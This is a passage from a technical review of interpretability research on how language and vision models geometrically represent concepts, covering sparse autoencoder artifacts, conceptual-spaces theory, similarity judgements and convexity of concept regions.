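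The model does use circles for this addition, but they represent numbers rather than days or months. Their periods are 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The number 14 lies at the same point as 4 on the circle with period 10, and with the even numbers on the circle with period 2. Together, the circles identify the sum. In layer 18, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer's total, perform most of the computation. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer's perceptron cut it only to 86%. Probes fitted to addition problems could also steer answers about months, days and hours, but this required pushing activations to ten times their natural radius. Later layers therefore probably use other information besides these circles.

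This fits the earlier interventions. Moving "Monday" around its circle changes which day the model starts from, and the circle at layer 28 appears after the model has computed its answer. Neither result shows that the model adds by rotating around a circle. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only questions that count forwards, and they did not determine how the model converts 14 to February. That conversion seems to cause many of the errors. When the model answered a month question incorrectly, such as "twenty months after October", swapping the activation from that question into an addition problem still produced the correct sum 63% of the time.

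## What sparse autoencoders recover

Engels and colleagues had to combine a group of dictionary vectors from a sparse autoencoder to find the circle of weekdays in GPT-2. The autoencoder breaks a circle into pieces because of its training objective, which also influences the angles between dictionary vectors. A pattern in the dictionary may therefore come from the model or from the autoencoder.

### One vector at a time

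A sparse autoencoder approximates each activation x as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ.

The dictionary vectors d₁ to dₙ all have length one, and b is a fixed offset. The coefficients f₁ to fₙ are never negative, and for any one activation most of them are zero. A feature fires when its coefficient is above zero. An encoder computes each coefficient from the activation, using a probe followed by a ReLU, so each feature has one vector for reading and another for writing. The standard version is trained to minimise the average of

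|x − reconstruction|² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ),

where λ sets the price of using the dictionary. The fixed length matters because the autoencoder could otherwise avoid the penalty by shrinking the coefficients and lengthening the vectors. A common variant, TopK, has no penalty and simply keeps the k largest coefficients.

The sparsity penalty sums the individual coefficients and has no term for pairs or groups. Training therefore encourages related vectors to activate together or lie close to one another only when this improves the reconstruction or lowers the penalty.

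The penalty favours narrow features. Because every dictionary vector has length one, the coefficients used to build a vector add up to at least that vector's length, and they equal it only when a single direction is used. For example, the point halfway between the two axes on a circle of radius one is at about (0.71, 0.71). Building it from the axes takes coefficients that add up to √2, or about 1.41, while a dictionary vector pointing straight at it needs a coefficient of only 1. Both reconstructions are perfect, so the penalty favours giving each day its own vector over using two shared axes. TopK has a similar bias, since the axes use two of the k coefficients and the dedicated vector uses only one.

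### Dictionary geometry at three scales

*The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025), an early survey of how dictionary vectors are positioned relative to one another, examined Gemma-2-2B at three scales.

At the smallest scale, Li and colleagues looked for parallelograms by clustering the differences between pairs of vectors. They found mostly noise in the dictionary, so they examined the model's activations at layer 0, using word pairs with known relations. The parallelograms were also poor there, partly because the largest component of the differences reflected word length. For example, "Switzerland" is much longer than "Bern", while "Austria" and "Vienna" are about equally long. After they removed such distractions with linear discriminant analysis, the vectors for the four words came much closer to forming a parallelogram.

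This evidence is weaker than it appears. The method uses the relation labels to choose which directions to keep, so it would tighten the groups somewhat even if the labels were arbitrary. Li and colleagues report no shuffled-label control for this step. The improved parallelograms are also made of activations, not dictionary vectors.

The evidence at the middle scale comes from the dictionary, which has about 16,000 vectors at layer 12. Li and colleagues ran 50,000 documents through the model and recorded which features fired within the same block of 256 tokens. They got the clearest results with the phi coefficient, the correlation between two yes/no variables. If two features each fire in 100 of 1,000 blocks and are independent, they are expected to share 10 blocks, which gives a phi of zero. If they share 55, phi is 0.5.

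They clustered the features by co-firing (phi), without using the vectors, and separately by cosine similarity. The two clusterings agreed more than they did when the cosine labels were randomly shuffled, by 954 standard deviations. A linear classifier also predicted a feature's co-firing cluster from its dictionary vector, 74 standard deviations better than it did from random vectors. One cluster fired mostly on code and mathematics. These results rule out chance, but they don't show how closely the clusterings agree, because with 16,000 features even a modest match would be many standard deviations from chance. Some agreement is also expected if features that occur together end up with overlapping vectors, as they do in Prieto and colleagues' networks.

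At the largest scale, the dictionary vectors spread unevenly. Their variance along each principal component fell roughly as a power of the component's rank, with an exponent of −0.47 at layer 12, in the middle of the model, and about −0.25 near the beginning and end. The first component therefore had about nine times the variance of the hundredth at layer 12, and about three times in the outer layers. The variance of the activations themselves fell much more slowly. Li and colleagues do not explain the difference, but the autoencoder may contribute to it by devoting many similar vectors to some topics and few to others.

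### Angles and human ratings

In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) tested whether angles between features match the associations people make. They did not use a sparse autoencoder, so they avoided its distortions but had to choose the features in advance.

The human ratings came from 1,750 people in the United States, who scored 360 words on 32 scales such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly. For each word, the researchers averaged a Llama model's activations over four prompts. To get a vector for each scale, they averaged the differences in activations within ten pairs of antonyms. On every scale, the words' positions along the vector correlated with their human ratings. The correlation was above 0.8 for the best scale and above 0.3 for the worst. The cosine between two scales' vectors also predicted how strongly people's ratings on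 those scales were correlated.

The first three components accounted for over 45% of the variance of the 32 vectors in the 3-billion-parameter model and over 33% in the 70-billion-parameter model. Any three components would account for 9% if the vectors were orthogonal and equally long. In both the survey and the models, the first component ran from good to bad. The second and third components matched less well individually, but the three together spanned similar spaces.

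These relations also affected what the models did. Kozlowski and Boutyline steered a word such as "piano" towards "beautiful" and asked whether the model associated it more with "soft" or "hard". The higher the cosine between two scales, the more steering along one changed the answer on the other. A linear reading predicts this, because adding a unit vector changes the projection onto another unit vector by exactly their cosine. The researchers changed the activation only at the word itself, so the effect had to pass through the rest of the model to reach the answer. Steering was about ten times weaker in the larger model, both on the intended scale and on the others.

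### Splitting and absorption

In a sparse autoencoder, the angle between two features also depends on the sparsity penalty. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) gives an example of splitting, in which a small dictionary has one feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, and a larger one has separate features for its letters, digits and other characters. Dorrell proves that in a wide enough dictionary, splitting continues until every direction in the data has its own vector. The number of features found for a concept therefore depends partly on the chosen dictionary size, and splitting is not evidence that the model lacks the broader concept.

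Splitting can be harmless if the parts are easy to recognise. Absorption is more troublesome because it leaves a feature that looks general but has hidden exceptions. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a feature in a Gemma-2-2B dictionary that fires on most words beginning with S but not on "short", where a more specific feature for that word fires instead.

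The specific feature had taken over the general one's function. Its dictionary vector had a cosine of 0.12 with a probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the general feature's, but it fired about five times as strongly and so contributed a similar amount in that direction. Switching it off impaired the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". After Chanin and colleagues removed the part of its vector that lay along the probe, switching the feature off no longer had a significant effect.

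A two-dimensional example shows the cause. Suppose "starts with S" adds (1, 0) to the activation and "short" adds (0, 1). The word "short" starts with S, so its activation is (1, 1).

1. With the dictionary vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the word needs two coefficients of 1, at a cost of 2.
2. With (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71), it needs a single coefficient of 1.41, at a cost of 1.41.
3. Both dictionaries reconstruct every S-word perfectly, so the penalty selects the second, in which the general feature is silent on "short".

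Hierarchy is necessary because it guarantees that (0, 1) never appears alone. The second dictionary could rebuild (0, 1) only by subtracting (1, 0), and coefficients cannot be negative. The sparsity penalty is also necessary, since the two dictionaries would otherwise be equally good. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features at right angles. An autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently. When a specific feature occurred only alongside a more general one, the specific feature's dictionary vector absorbed the general feature, and the general feature's own vector fired only when the specific feature was absent. Dorrell proves more generally that an optimal dictionary never contains a feature that fires only while another one is firing.

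Absorption changes the geometry as well as the firing. In the example, the two true features are at right angles, but the dictionary vectors are 45 degrees apart, so someone measuring relations in this dictionary would find a similarity that the autoencoder created. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and adjusting the size or sparsity did not remove it.

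Newer designs build hierarchy into training. Matryoshka autoencoders train the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on its own, which encourages that part to learn broad features. *Tree SAE* (2026) learns explicit parent and child features, though the vectors for some children point away from the activations they should describe. *When Trees Are Not Enough* (2026) warns that inferring parent-child links after training, based on which features fire together, can produce spurious relations when features are redundant or overlap.

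### Curves covered in patches

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* asks what happens to concepts that vary smoothly, such as ages, temperatures and colours. It models an activation as a sum of points, each on its own curve or surface. A dictionary could represent a curve in three ways:

| Regime | Which vectors fire along the curve |
|---|---|
| Capture | The same small group everywhere, with changing coefficients |
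| Shattering | A different vector for each stretch, with little overlap |
| Dilution | Many overlapping, partly redundant vectors |

A theorem guarantees capture if the curve lies in a k-dimensional space spanned by k dictionary vectors, the reconstruction error is small, and every pair of vectors in the dictionary has an absolute cosine below 1/(2k − 1). For a flat circle, k = 2, so all the vectors must be more than 70 degrees apart. The two vectors in the absorption example are only 45 degrees apart, so they violate this condition. The theorem also assumes an ideal procedure for choosing the coefficients, which a trained encoder only approximates.

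The first experiments used artificial data, with 48 circles, spheres, spirals and other shapes placed in 128 dimensions and four of them active in each input. Capture was best when k, the number of coefficients the autoencoder could use, was about four. With a larger k, the autoencoder moved towards dilution. In a language model, nobody knows how many shapes are active at once, so that number can't guide the choice of k.

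They then tested layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B with five types of autoencoder, including the standard and TopK versions. The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 vectors, and the main analysis kept only dictionaries that explained more than 85% of the variance in the activations. For each of nine concepts, the researchers selected the most useful vectors one by one and measured how well the selection reproduced the concept's curve. The fit kept improving well after the number of vectors exceeded the number of dimensions the curve occupies, so no compact group captured the curve, which is the pattern called dilution. Most of the vectors involved covered only part of a curve. On the curve of years, some features fired for years with the same last digit, and others marked the decade. For days of the week, individual features responded mainly to particular days.

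A single feature can therefore be misleading even if it has a clear label. For example, it is hard to tell from a feature that fires on 1987, 1997 and 2007 that it is part of a curve of years, and steering with that feature alone can push the activation off the curve.

### Reading vectors in groups

The paper proposes interpreting groups of features that cover the same curve. The difficulty is finding them. Engels and colleagues had grouped vectors by cosine similarity, but two vectors that span a circle can be orthogonal, and two that cover different stretches of a curve need not be similar either. Instead, the researchers fitted an Ising model, originally a model of magnets, to the pattern of firing:

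P(s) is proportional to exp( Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ ).

Here sᵢ is +1 if feature i fires and −1 if it doesn't, and hᵢ accounts for how often it fires overall. Once the other features are taken into account, the coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if features i and j tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Negative couplings are informative too, because features that cover different parts of the same curve will rarely fire at the same point.

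The researchers compared five measures of similarity on three features each for colours, days and temperature. The Ising couplings and a simpler measure, the probability that one feature fires given that another does, separated the three concepts most clearly. Cosine similarity between dictionary vectors failed to separate them. This doesn't contradict Li and colleagues, because their clusters covered topics as broad as code and whole English documents, while each group here divides up a single concept. But nine features are a small sample for choosing a method, and Engels and colleagues recovered circles using cosine similarity.

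The Ising method, applied to a whole dictionary without labels, found groups for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a group nobody had looked for, which tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is.

Checking whether a group of features covers a curve requires examples labelled with known values. The researchers prepared a dataset for each of the nine concepts, ranging from 99 sentences about people's ages to about 5,000 sentences of different lengths. Finding groups without labels postpones this work, since someone still has to work out what each group represents. The result also depends on the similarity measure and the clustering method. A dictionary of 32,768 vectors contains about 537 million pairs to compare, and features that take part in several concepts make the groups less distinct. The paper calls the use of groups a workaround until there are autoencoders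 that learn curves directly.

### Training the same dictionary twice

*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Paulo and Belrose in which two dictionaries for Llama 3 8B shared only about 30% of their features. If dictionary vectors were the model's own units, a second autoencoder trained on the same activations should recover the same ones.

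More recent figures are higher but vary widely. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting values. They counted a feature as found again if another dictionary had a vector with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. For random vectors with 768 entries, that is about 19 standard deviations from zero, so chance matches are not a concern. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries. The type of autoencoder made a large difference:

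| Autoencoder | Typical number of active features | In at least 95% of runs | In at most 5% of runs | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard penalty | 62 | 81% | 0.3% | 83% |
| TopK | 32 | 62% | 5% | 86% |
| TopK | 64 | 52% | 10% | 89% |
| TopK | 80 | 50% | 12% | 90% |

The standard autoencoder gave the most repeatable features but the worst reconstructions. Training for longer helped only up to a point. With 10 billion training tokens, about 8% of the TopK features still almost never reappeared.

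Lim and colleagues found the same dependence on k in Pythia-70M, a much smaller model. They trained three dictionaries, and 64% of the features had a match in both of the other dictionaries when k was 64, and 56% when k was 128. When k was 256, the share fell to 3.4%, or about 16% of the features that fired often enough to count. That setting is hardly sparse, since the activations have only 512 entries. Both teams fed the data to every run in the same order, which probably makes matches more likely.

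Lim and colleagues found that features with close neighbours in the dictionary were more repeatable than isolated ones, the opposite of what they had expected. The matched features also fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the next-best matches were almost uncorrelated with the original. This is evidence against the explanation that a crowded region just makes it easy to find some vector within the threshold. Lim and colleagues suggest that crowded regions may hold important concepts that every training run has to cover.

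Gerasimov and colleagues found that the features that don't reappear across runs occupy a smaller part of the activation space than the stable ones, and that this part is much the same in every run. They reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 80 features pointed in general directions and 20 shared a plane. Autoencoders found the 80 again almost every time, but each of the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because there are many ways to choose vectors within a plane. The shared plane, a relation between features, is therefore more repeatable than any of the vectors in it. Removing unstable features did far less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing stable ones, so this relation concerns the less important part of the dictionary.

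*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* reports a similar contrast across types of autoencoder. Their dictionary vectors matched poorly, but the positions that their features jointly assigned to points on a given curve agreed closely. Part of this agreement is automatic, because any autoencoder that reconstructs the activations well must preserve the curve in some form.

Repeatability is a useful check because a failed autoencoder can still do well on the usual scores. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable features largely disappeared, yet automatically written feature descriptions could still score well. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed either the dictionary vectors or the firing patterns at random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73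 for editing a model's behaviour, while fully trained ones scored 0.90 and 0.72.

### Vectors that match but never fire

Even a nearly perfect match between a dictionary vector and a true feature doesn't guarantee that the autoencoder detects the feature. Bal tested this in the toy network that represents 22 features in eight dimensions, where the true vectors are known. For each feature, Bal found the closest dictionary vector, ignoring sign, and checked whether it fired when only that feature was present.

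The paper's headline figure of 77% comes from the first run, in which 17 of the 22 closest vectors in a deliberately poor autoencoder never fired. Only one of those 17 had passed the usual threshold for a match, a cosine of 0.90. A second, more carefully controlled run gives a fairer estimate. Among features that passed the threshold, 3 of 18 matched a vector that never fired in the poor autoencoder, and 2 of 22 did in a good one, with cosines between 0.986 and 0.9998.

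All five cases had the same cause. The toy network had placed two features on one line, pointing in opposite directions, and the autoencoder had learned a single vector for both. If sign is ignored, this vector matches each feature almost perfectly. But its coefficient cannot be negative, so it fires for only one of them. Subtracting the vector still steers the other feature. In the good autoencoder, this changed the intended output 203 and 310 times as much as it changed the others on average. Monitoring that vector's coefficient would therefore not detect the second feature, even though the vector can be used to control it.

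Bal also audited a public GPT-2 dictionary using 83 hand-written concepts. With the threshold for a match lowered to 0.5, seven concepts had a match, and for one of them the matching feature never fired when the concept was present. One dictionary vector was the closest match for eight unrelated concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. The cause is unclear because Bal estimated each concept's direction from only eight prompts with the concept and eight without it.

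## Conceptual spaces from cognitive science

A sparse autoencoder assigns each concept a vector, but in an older theory from cognitive science, a concept is a region of a space. The Swedish cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors set out this theory in his book *Conceptual Spaces* (2000). According to the theory, people represent things as points in a space whose dimensions are features such as hue or sweetness, and a concept such as "red" covers part of that space. The theory is about human minds, but researchers can also test its claims about order, distance and shape on neural networks.

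### Dimensions, domains and regions

*Interacting Conceptual Spaces I* (Bolt, Coecke and colleagues, 2017) summarises the theory of conceptual spaces. Its basic units are quality dimensions, such as weight, height, hue and brightness. Two dimensions are integral if nothing can have a value on one without having a value on the other. Anything with a hue also has a saturation and a brightness, so these three are integral. Hue and height are separable, because each can take a value independently of the other. A domain, such as colour or taste, is a set of integral dimensions, and a conceptual space links several domains.

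Distance within a domain is the ordinary straight-line, or Euclidean, distance. Distances from different domains add up, like blocks walked along a street grid. If two fruits differ by 3 in sweetness and 4 in sourness, they are 5 apart in taste. If they also differ by 2 in size, the total distance between them is 7.

Gärdenfors's central claim is that natural properties occupy convex regions. A region is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points, so if red is convex, every shade between two reds is also red. The claim covers only natural concepts, roughly those that many languages have words for and that people learn without much instruction. The overlap of two convex regions is always convex, but their union may not be, so "red or green" may not be convex even if red and green each are. As Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023) point out in *On convex decision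 regions in deep network representations*, any invertible linear change of coordinates preserves convexity. Unlike an angle, convexity therefore does not depend on the choice of inner product.

### Classifying by the nearest prototype

Convex regions follow naturally if people classify things by comparing them with prototypes, the most typical members of each category. Eleanor Rosch's experiments in the 1970s showed that some members of familiar concepts are more typical than others, which does not fit the classical view of concepts as lists of necessary and sufficient conditions. Lieto, Chella and Frixione (2017) note in *Conceptual Spaces for Cognitive Architectures* that there are competing theories, such as the theory that people compare new things with particular examples they remember. The evidence suggests that people use both prototypes and remembered examples.

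Suppose that someone knows two fruits and meets a third, with each quality scored from 0 to 10:

| | Sweetness | Sourness | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemon prototype | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| Banana prototype | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| New fruit | 4 | 6 | 7 |

In taste, the new fruit is √(2² + 3²) = 3.6 from the lemon and √(4² + 5²) = 6.4 from the banana, so it is classified as a lemon by taste alone. Length is a separate domain, so the distance in length is added to the distance in taste. The totals are 3.6 + 4 = 7.6 for the lemon and 6.4 + 0 = 6.4 for the banana, which makes the banana the closer match. If all three dimensions belonged to one domain, the distances would be 5.4 and 6.4, and the fruit would be classified as a lemon. The classification can therefore depend on how the dimensions are divided into domains.

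Within one domain, a short calculation shows why prototypes produce convex regions. A point x is closer to prototype p than to prototype q if |x − p|² < |x − q|². The |x|² on each side cancels, which leaves

2x · (q − p) < |q|² − |p|².

The points at least as close to a prototype p as to one rival prototype form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The region for p is the overlap of these half-spaces, one for each rival, so it is convex. Bolt and colleagues' taste domain works this way. They describe a taste by its shares of sweet, sour, bitter and salt, and count it as sweet if no other share is larger than the sweet share. These are exactly the tastes that are at least as close to pure sweetness as to any other pure taste.

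The calculation fails for city-block distance. Take two domains with one dimension each, and prototypes at (0, 0) and (8, 4). The point (5, 0) is 5 from the first prototype and 7 from the second, and the point (1, 8) is 9 from the first and 11 from the second, so both points belong to the first concept. But the point halfway between them, (3, 4), is 7 from the first prototype and 5 from the second, so it belongs to the second concept. Convexity is therefore an extra assumption for concepts that span several domains, such as those expressed by most nouns.

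### Tversky's objections

Any distance is the same in both directions, and the direct distance between two points is never longer than a detour through a third, a rule known as the triangle inequality. In 1977 the psychologist Amos Tversky argued that human similarity judgements break both rules. People tend to rate North Korea as more similar to China than China to North Korea, for example. Tversky's alternative, which *Semantic Conditional Similarity (SCS)* (2026) reviews, compares lists of features instead of positions:

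similarity(a, b) = θ × common features − α × features of a alone − β × features of b alone.

Suppose the two countries share three features, China has six others and North Korea has one. If θ is 1, α is 0.5 and β is 0.2, the similarity of North Korea to China is 3 − 0.5 − 1.2 = 1.3, and the similarity of China to North Korea is 3 − 3 − 0.2 = −0.2.

Tversky's example against the triangle inequality also used countries. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are near each other, and Cuba was similar to Russia in its politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all.

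Defenders of conceptual spaces reply that context changes the weight of each domain. Suppose Jamaica, Cuba and Russia are at 0, 1 and 9 in geography and at 0, 8 and 9 in politics. With equal weights of 0.5, the distances are 4.5, 4.5 and 9, which satisfy the triangle inequality. If people compare Jamaica with Cuba only on geography, and Cuba with Russia only on politics, those two distances shrink to 1 while the third stays at 9, which violates the inequality. Changing weights can also explain asymmetry if the country named second determines them. But if the weights can change with every comparison, they can fit almost any set of judgements. The reply is informative only if something other than the judgements fixes the weights in advance, such as a context stated in the question.

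Cosine similarity cannot capture asymmetry either. *Rethinking Word Similarity* (2025) instead proposes counting how often a classifier mistakes one word for another, since it may mistake the first word for the second more often than the reverse. *Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models* (2024) repeated the country test and found that models' ratings also changed with the order of the names, though not always significantly. A single fixed distance between two countries' vectors therefore cannot fully explain a model's ratings.

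### Colour

Colour is a good first test because psychologists have mapped how people perceive it. In the CIELAB colour space, which has dimensions for lightness, red–green and blue–yellow, distances between colours roughly match the differences people see. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) compared CIELAB with the representations of three early language models trained only on text. Their colour data came from 51 people who had named 330 colour chips.

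For the 18 most common colour names, they averaged each model's activations over 366 template sentences, such as "the skirt is red". They then calculated the similarity of every pair of names in the model and in CIELAB, and compared the two lists with Kendall's τ. This is the share of comparisons on which the lists agree about which pair is more similar, minus the share on which they disagree. They also fitted a linear map from the activations to CIELAB, and scored it by the share of variance it explained minus the share explained after they had shuffled the chips' colours. These are the results for each model's best layer and for two simpler methods:

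| Source of the vectors | Agreement on similarity (τ) | Linear map score |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| ELECTRA | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| fastText, with one fixed vector per word | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Co-occurrence counts, best version | 0.17 | 0.71 |

A τ of 0.24 means that the two lists agree on 62% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. Shuffling the colours removed the effect. The structure is real but weak, and fixed word vectors reproduce nearly all of it.

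The linear map's much higher scores may be weak evidence about the models. For each chip, Abdou and colleagues averaged the vectors of the names people had given it. Eighteen vectors with hundreds of entries each are almost always linearly independent, so a linear map can use the average to recover the proportion of people who chose each name, even if the vectors contain no information about colour. Those proportions already predict the chip's colour. Shuffling the chips' colours also breaks the link between the proportions and colour, so the control does not isolate the model's contribution. BERT's results for colour names without a sentence support this explanation. Averaged over layers, τ was only 0.01, but the linear map still scored 0.73. Replacing the 18 name vectors with random ones would be a better control.

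Newer work confirms that language models represent colour similarity, but finds that how well they do so depends on the layer. In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), agreement with CIELAB was strongest in early to middle layers and declined towards the output. It was also stronger for descriptions with a basic colour term than for figurative ones. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) cites Wickramanayaka and Oizumi's comparison of sixteen networks that process images, in which CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, came closest to human similarity judgements. Agreement on colour names is less consistent. *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026) tested 162 models of CLIP's type on 100 words, and many of their errors were well above the human baseline.

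### Taste, mass and size

Most foods have no word for how sweet or bitter they are, so taste is a harder test for a model trained on text. Chatterjee, Gajbhiye and Schockaert (2023), in *Cabbage Sweeter than Cake?*, used ratings of 590 foods by twelve trained assessors. They ranked the foods by the probability that GPT-3 gave to "sweet" after "apple tastes", for example, and did the same for five other qualities. The rank correlations with the assessors were:

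| Model | Sweet | Salty | Sour | Bitter | Umami | Fatty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Ada (smallest) | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| GPT-3 Davinci (largest) | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| DeBERTa | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.64 |

DeBERTa is hundreds of times smaller than Davinci, but Chatterjee and colleagues fine-tuned it on common properties of objects. Davinci made some strange mistakes, ranking cooked green cabbage 49th for sweetness and chocolate with nuts 201st. GPT-4 could not rank all 590 foods, but it was right 99% of the time about which of two things was taller or larger.

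In *Extracting Conceptual Spaces from LLMs Using Prototype Embeddings*, Kumar, Chatterjee and Schockaert (2025) looked for the dimensions in a model's activations instead of its answers. They took the vector for "a very sweet food" as the sweetness dimension and scored each food by its dot product with this vector. In Llama 3 8B, this method correctly picked which of two foods had more of a taste quality only 53.5% of the time, averaged over six qualities, which is barely better than guessing. The vectors for the descriptions and the foods lay in different parts of the space. Accuracy rose to 72.7% after they fine-tuned the model to place descriptions near matching examples, such as "a tall mountain" near Mount Everest. The fine-tuning used no taste ratings, and the resulting sweetness scores correlated with human scores at 0.75.

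The low first figure shows only that the description does not point along a sweetness direction; the original model may still have one. Kozlowski and Boutyline found usable directions for scales such as soft–hard by subtracting antonyms. The order of items along a given scale is well supported if researchers first find the right direction.

### Agreement with human similarity judgements

Colour and taste are single domains, but whole objects can test whether models combine domains as people do. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes a study by Du and others in which people, ChatGPT-3.5 and a Gemini model that handles images picked the odd one out among objects from a set of 1,854. From 4.7 million of these choices, the researchers fitted a 66-dimensional space for people and for each model that predicts their choices. The models' spaces closely matched the human one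 and matched activity in brain regions that respond to faces and places.

Other comparisons find less agreement between models and people. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026), five language models and 20 people rated 766 words on ten dimensions. Larger models agreed more with people, but size accounted for only 16% of the variation in agreement. The dimension most distinct from the others was whether something is alive in the models' ratings, but space in people's ratings.

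A model can match people's individual ratings without matching the relations among the rated items. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) compared human and model ratings of sentences, some containing sarcasm or slang. Models matched the human ratings fairly well but matched the pattern of similarities among sentences much less well. These patterns correlated at 0.75 to 0.85 between people.

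### Convexity in network layers

Tětková and colleagues tested convexity in networks for images, speech, text, body movement and blood cells. For each class, such as a spoken digit, they took pairs of examples that the network assigns to it and measured two things:

1. Straight-line convexity: they placed ten evenly spaced points on the line between the two activations, ran each through the remaining layers, and counted how many the network still assigned to the class.
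2. Graph convexity: they linked every activation to its ten nearest neighbours, found the shortest path between the two examples, and counted how many steps on the path belonged to the class. This allows for regions that follow a curved surface.

With random labels, graph convexity is about one divided by the number of classes, or 0.25 for the four kinds of movement. Scores with the real labels were significantly higher in every type of data, and fine-tuning a network on the classes generally raised them.

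Straight-line convexity is automatic in the last layer, because each class's score is a weighted sum of the activation's entries, so a class that scores highest at two points also scores highest at every point between them. Only the earlier layers therefore provide evidence about whether concepts form convex regions. Random labels are also a weak baseline, since any classes whose members lie close together would beat it, even if their regions were not quite convex. Not every natural category is convex in these spaces. Each day of the week may have a convex region, but the ring formed by all seven is not convex, because a straight line between two days leaves the ring.

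Gärdenfors also expected convex concepts to be easier to learn. Classes that were more convex before fine-tuning tended to have higher recall afterwards, meaning the network identified a larger share of their members. The correlations were 0.22 and 0.24, so convexity accounts for about 5 or 6% of the variation in recall, although Tětková and colleagues call the association strong.

### Regions bounded by attributes

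Convex regions can come from prototypes or from lists of attributes. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) starts from formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics that defines a concept as a set of objects paired with a set of attributes. The objects are all those that have every attribute in the set, and the attributes are all those that the objects share. In a world with only a dove, an eagle and a wolf, "flies" is paired with the dove and the eagle, "hunts" with the eagle and the wolf, and "flies and hunts" with the eagle alone.

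Xiong gives each attribute a direction and a threshold. An object has the attribute if the dot product of its vector with the direction reaches the threshold, which makes the attribute a half-space. A concept with several attributes is the overlap of their half-spaces, so it is convex.

Treating birds of prey as a region, rather than a single direction, predicts that flying better cannot make up for not hunting. Let (1, 0) stand for flying and (0, 1) for hunting, both with a threshold of 0.5, and put the eagle at (0.8, 0.9). If (1, 1) were the direction for birds of prey, the eagle would score 1.7, but a bird at (2, 0), which flies very well and never hunts, would score higher, at 2. The region excludes this bird because its hunting coordinate is below 0.5.

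Xiong tested the account on five areas of WordNet with three language models. Since WordNet does not list attributes, GPT-4o wrote them and decided which objects had them. Xiong estimated the directions with linear discriminant analysis and compared them with simpler averages and random directions. For Llama 3.1 8B, these are the F1 scores, which combine how many of the model's positive answers are right with how many of the true cases it finds:

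| Test and method | Animals | Plants | Food | Events | Cognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes, fitted directions | 82.5 | 82.4 | 80.1 | 71.5 | 75.0 |
| Attributes, averages | 63.7 | 63.3 | 68.1 | 63.9 | 68.4 |
| Attributes, random | 45.3 | 47.3 | 46.4 | 48.6 | 50.1 |
| Subcategories, fitted directions | 77.1 | 70.4 | 75.4 | 68.3 | 69.6 |
| Subcategories, averages | 66.7 | 63.8 | 55.7 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
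| Subcategories, random | 47.3 | 47.6 | 33.3 | 50.2 | 49.8 |

Many attributes therefore correspond fairly well to half-spaces, at least as GPT-4o labelled them. The evidence for the lattice, the ordering of concepts by inclusion, is weaker. Any table of objects and attributes produces a lattice, even a random one, so finding one proves nothing about the model. Because the score for subcategories is a weighted average over attributes, a strong attribute can partly offset a missing one, so the score does not directly test the prediction about birds of prey.

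Xiong also combined pairs of concepts. The most specific category that includes both dogs and wolves came out sensibly as "predator", "animal" and "canine". The overlap of two concepts should contain only things that are both, but the results were only similar to the two concepts. "Horse" and "zebra" gave "pony" and "stallion", and "dog" and "wolf" gave "puppy" and "terrier".

### Sums of regions in a vision model

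In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied DINOv2, a vision model trained on unlabelled images. They propose that each concept in an image patch has its own region, so a patch can represent a rabbit, brown fur and a fluffy texture at once. They first trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 dictionary vectors. These vectors overlapped more than nearly orthogonal features should, and the representations of patches from a single image varied smoothly between a few extreme points.

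They hypothesise that an activation is the sum of one point from each of several convex regions. The corners of each region are landmarks, such as "rabbit" among animals or "brown" among colours. The set of all such sums is called the Minkowski sum of the regions. For example, adding every point of a horizontal line segment to every point of a vertical one gives a rectangle.

The design of transformers gives a reason to expect this. An attention head, the part of a layer that moves information between positions, outputs a weighted average of vectors, with positive weights that add up to one. Such an average of three vectors lies in the triangle between them, and an average of more vectors lies in a larger convex shape. A layer has several heads and adds up their outputs. However, this argument covers only attention, and each layer's multilayer perceptron also adds vectors.

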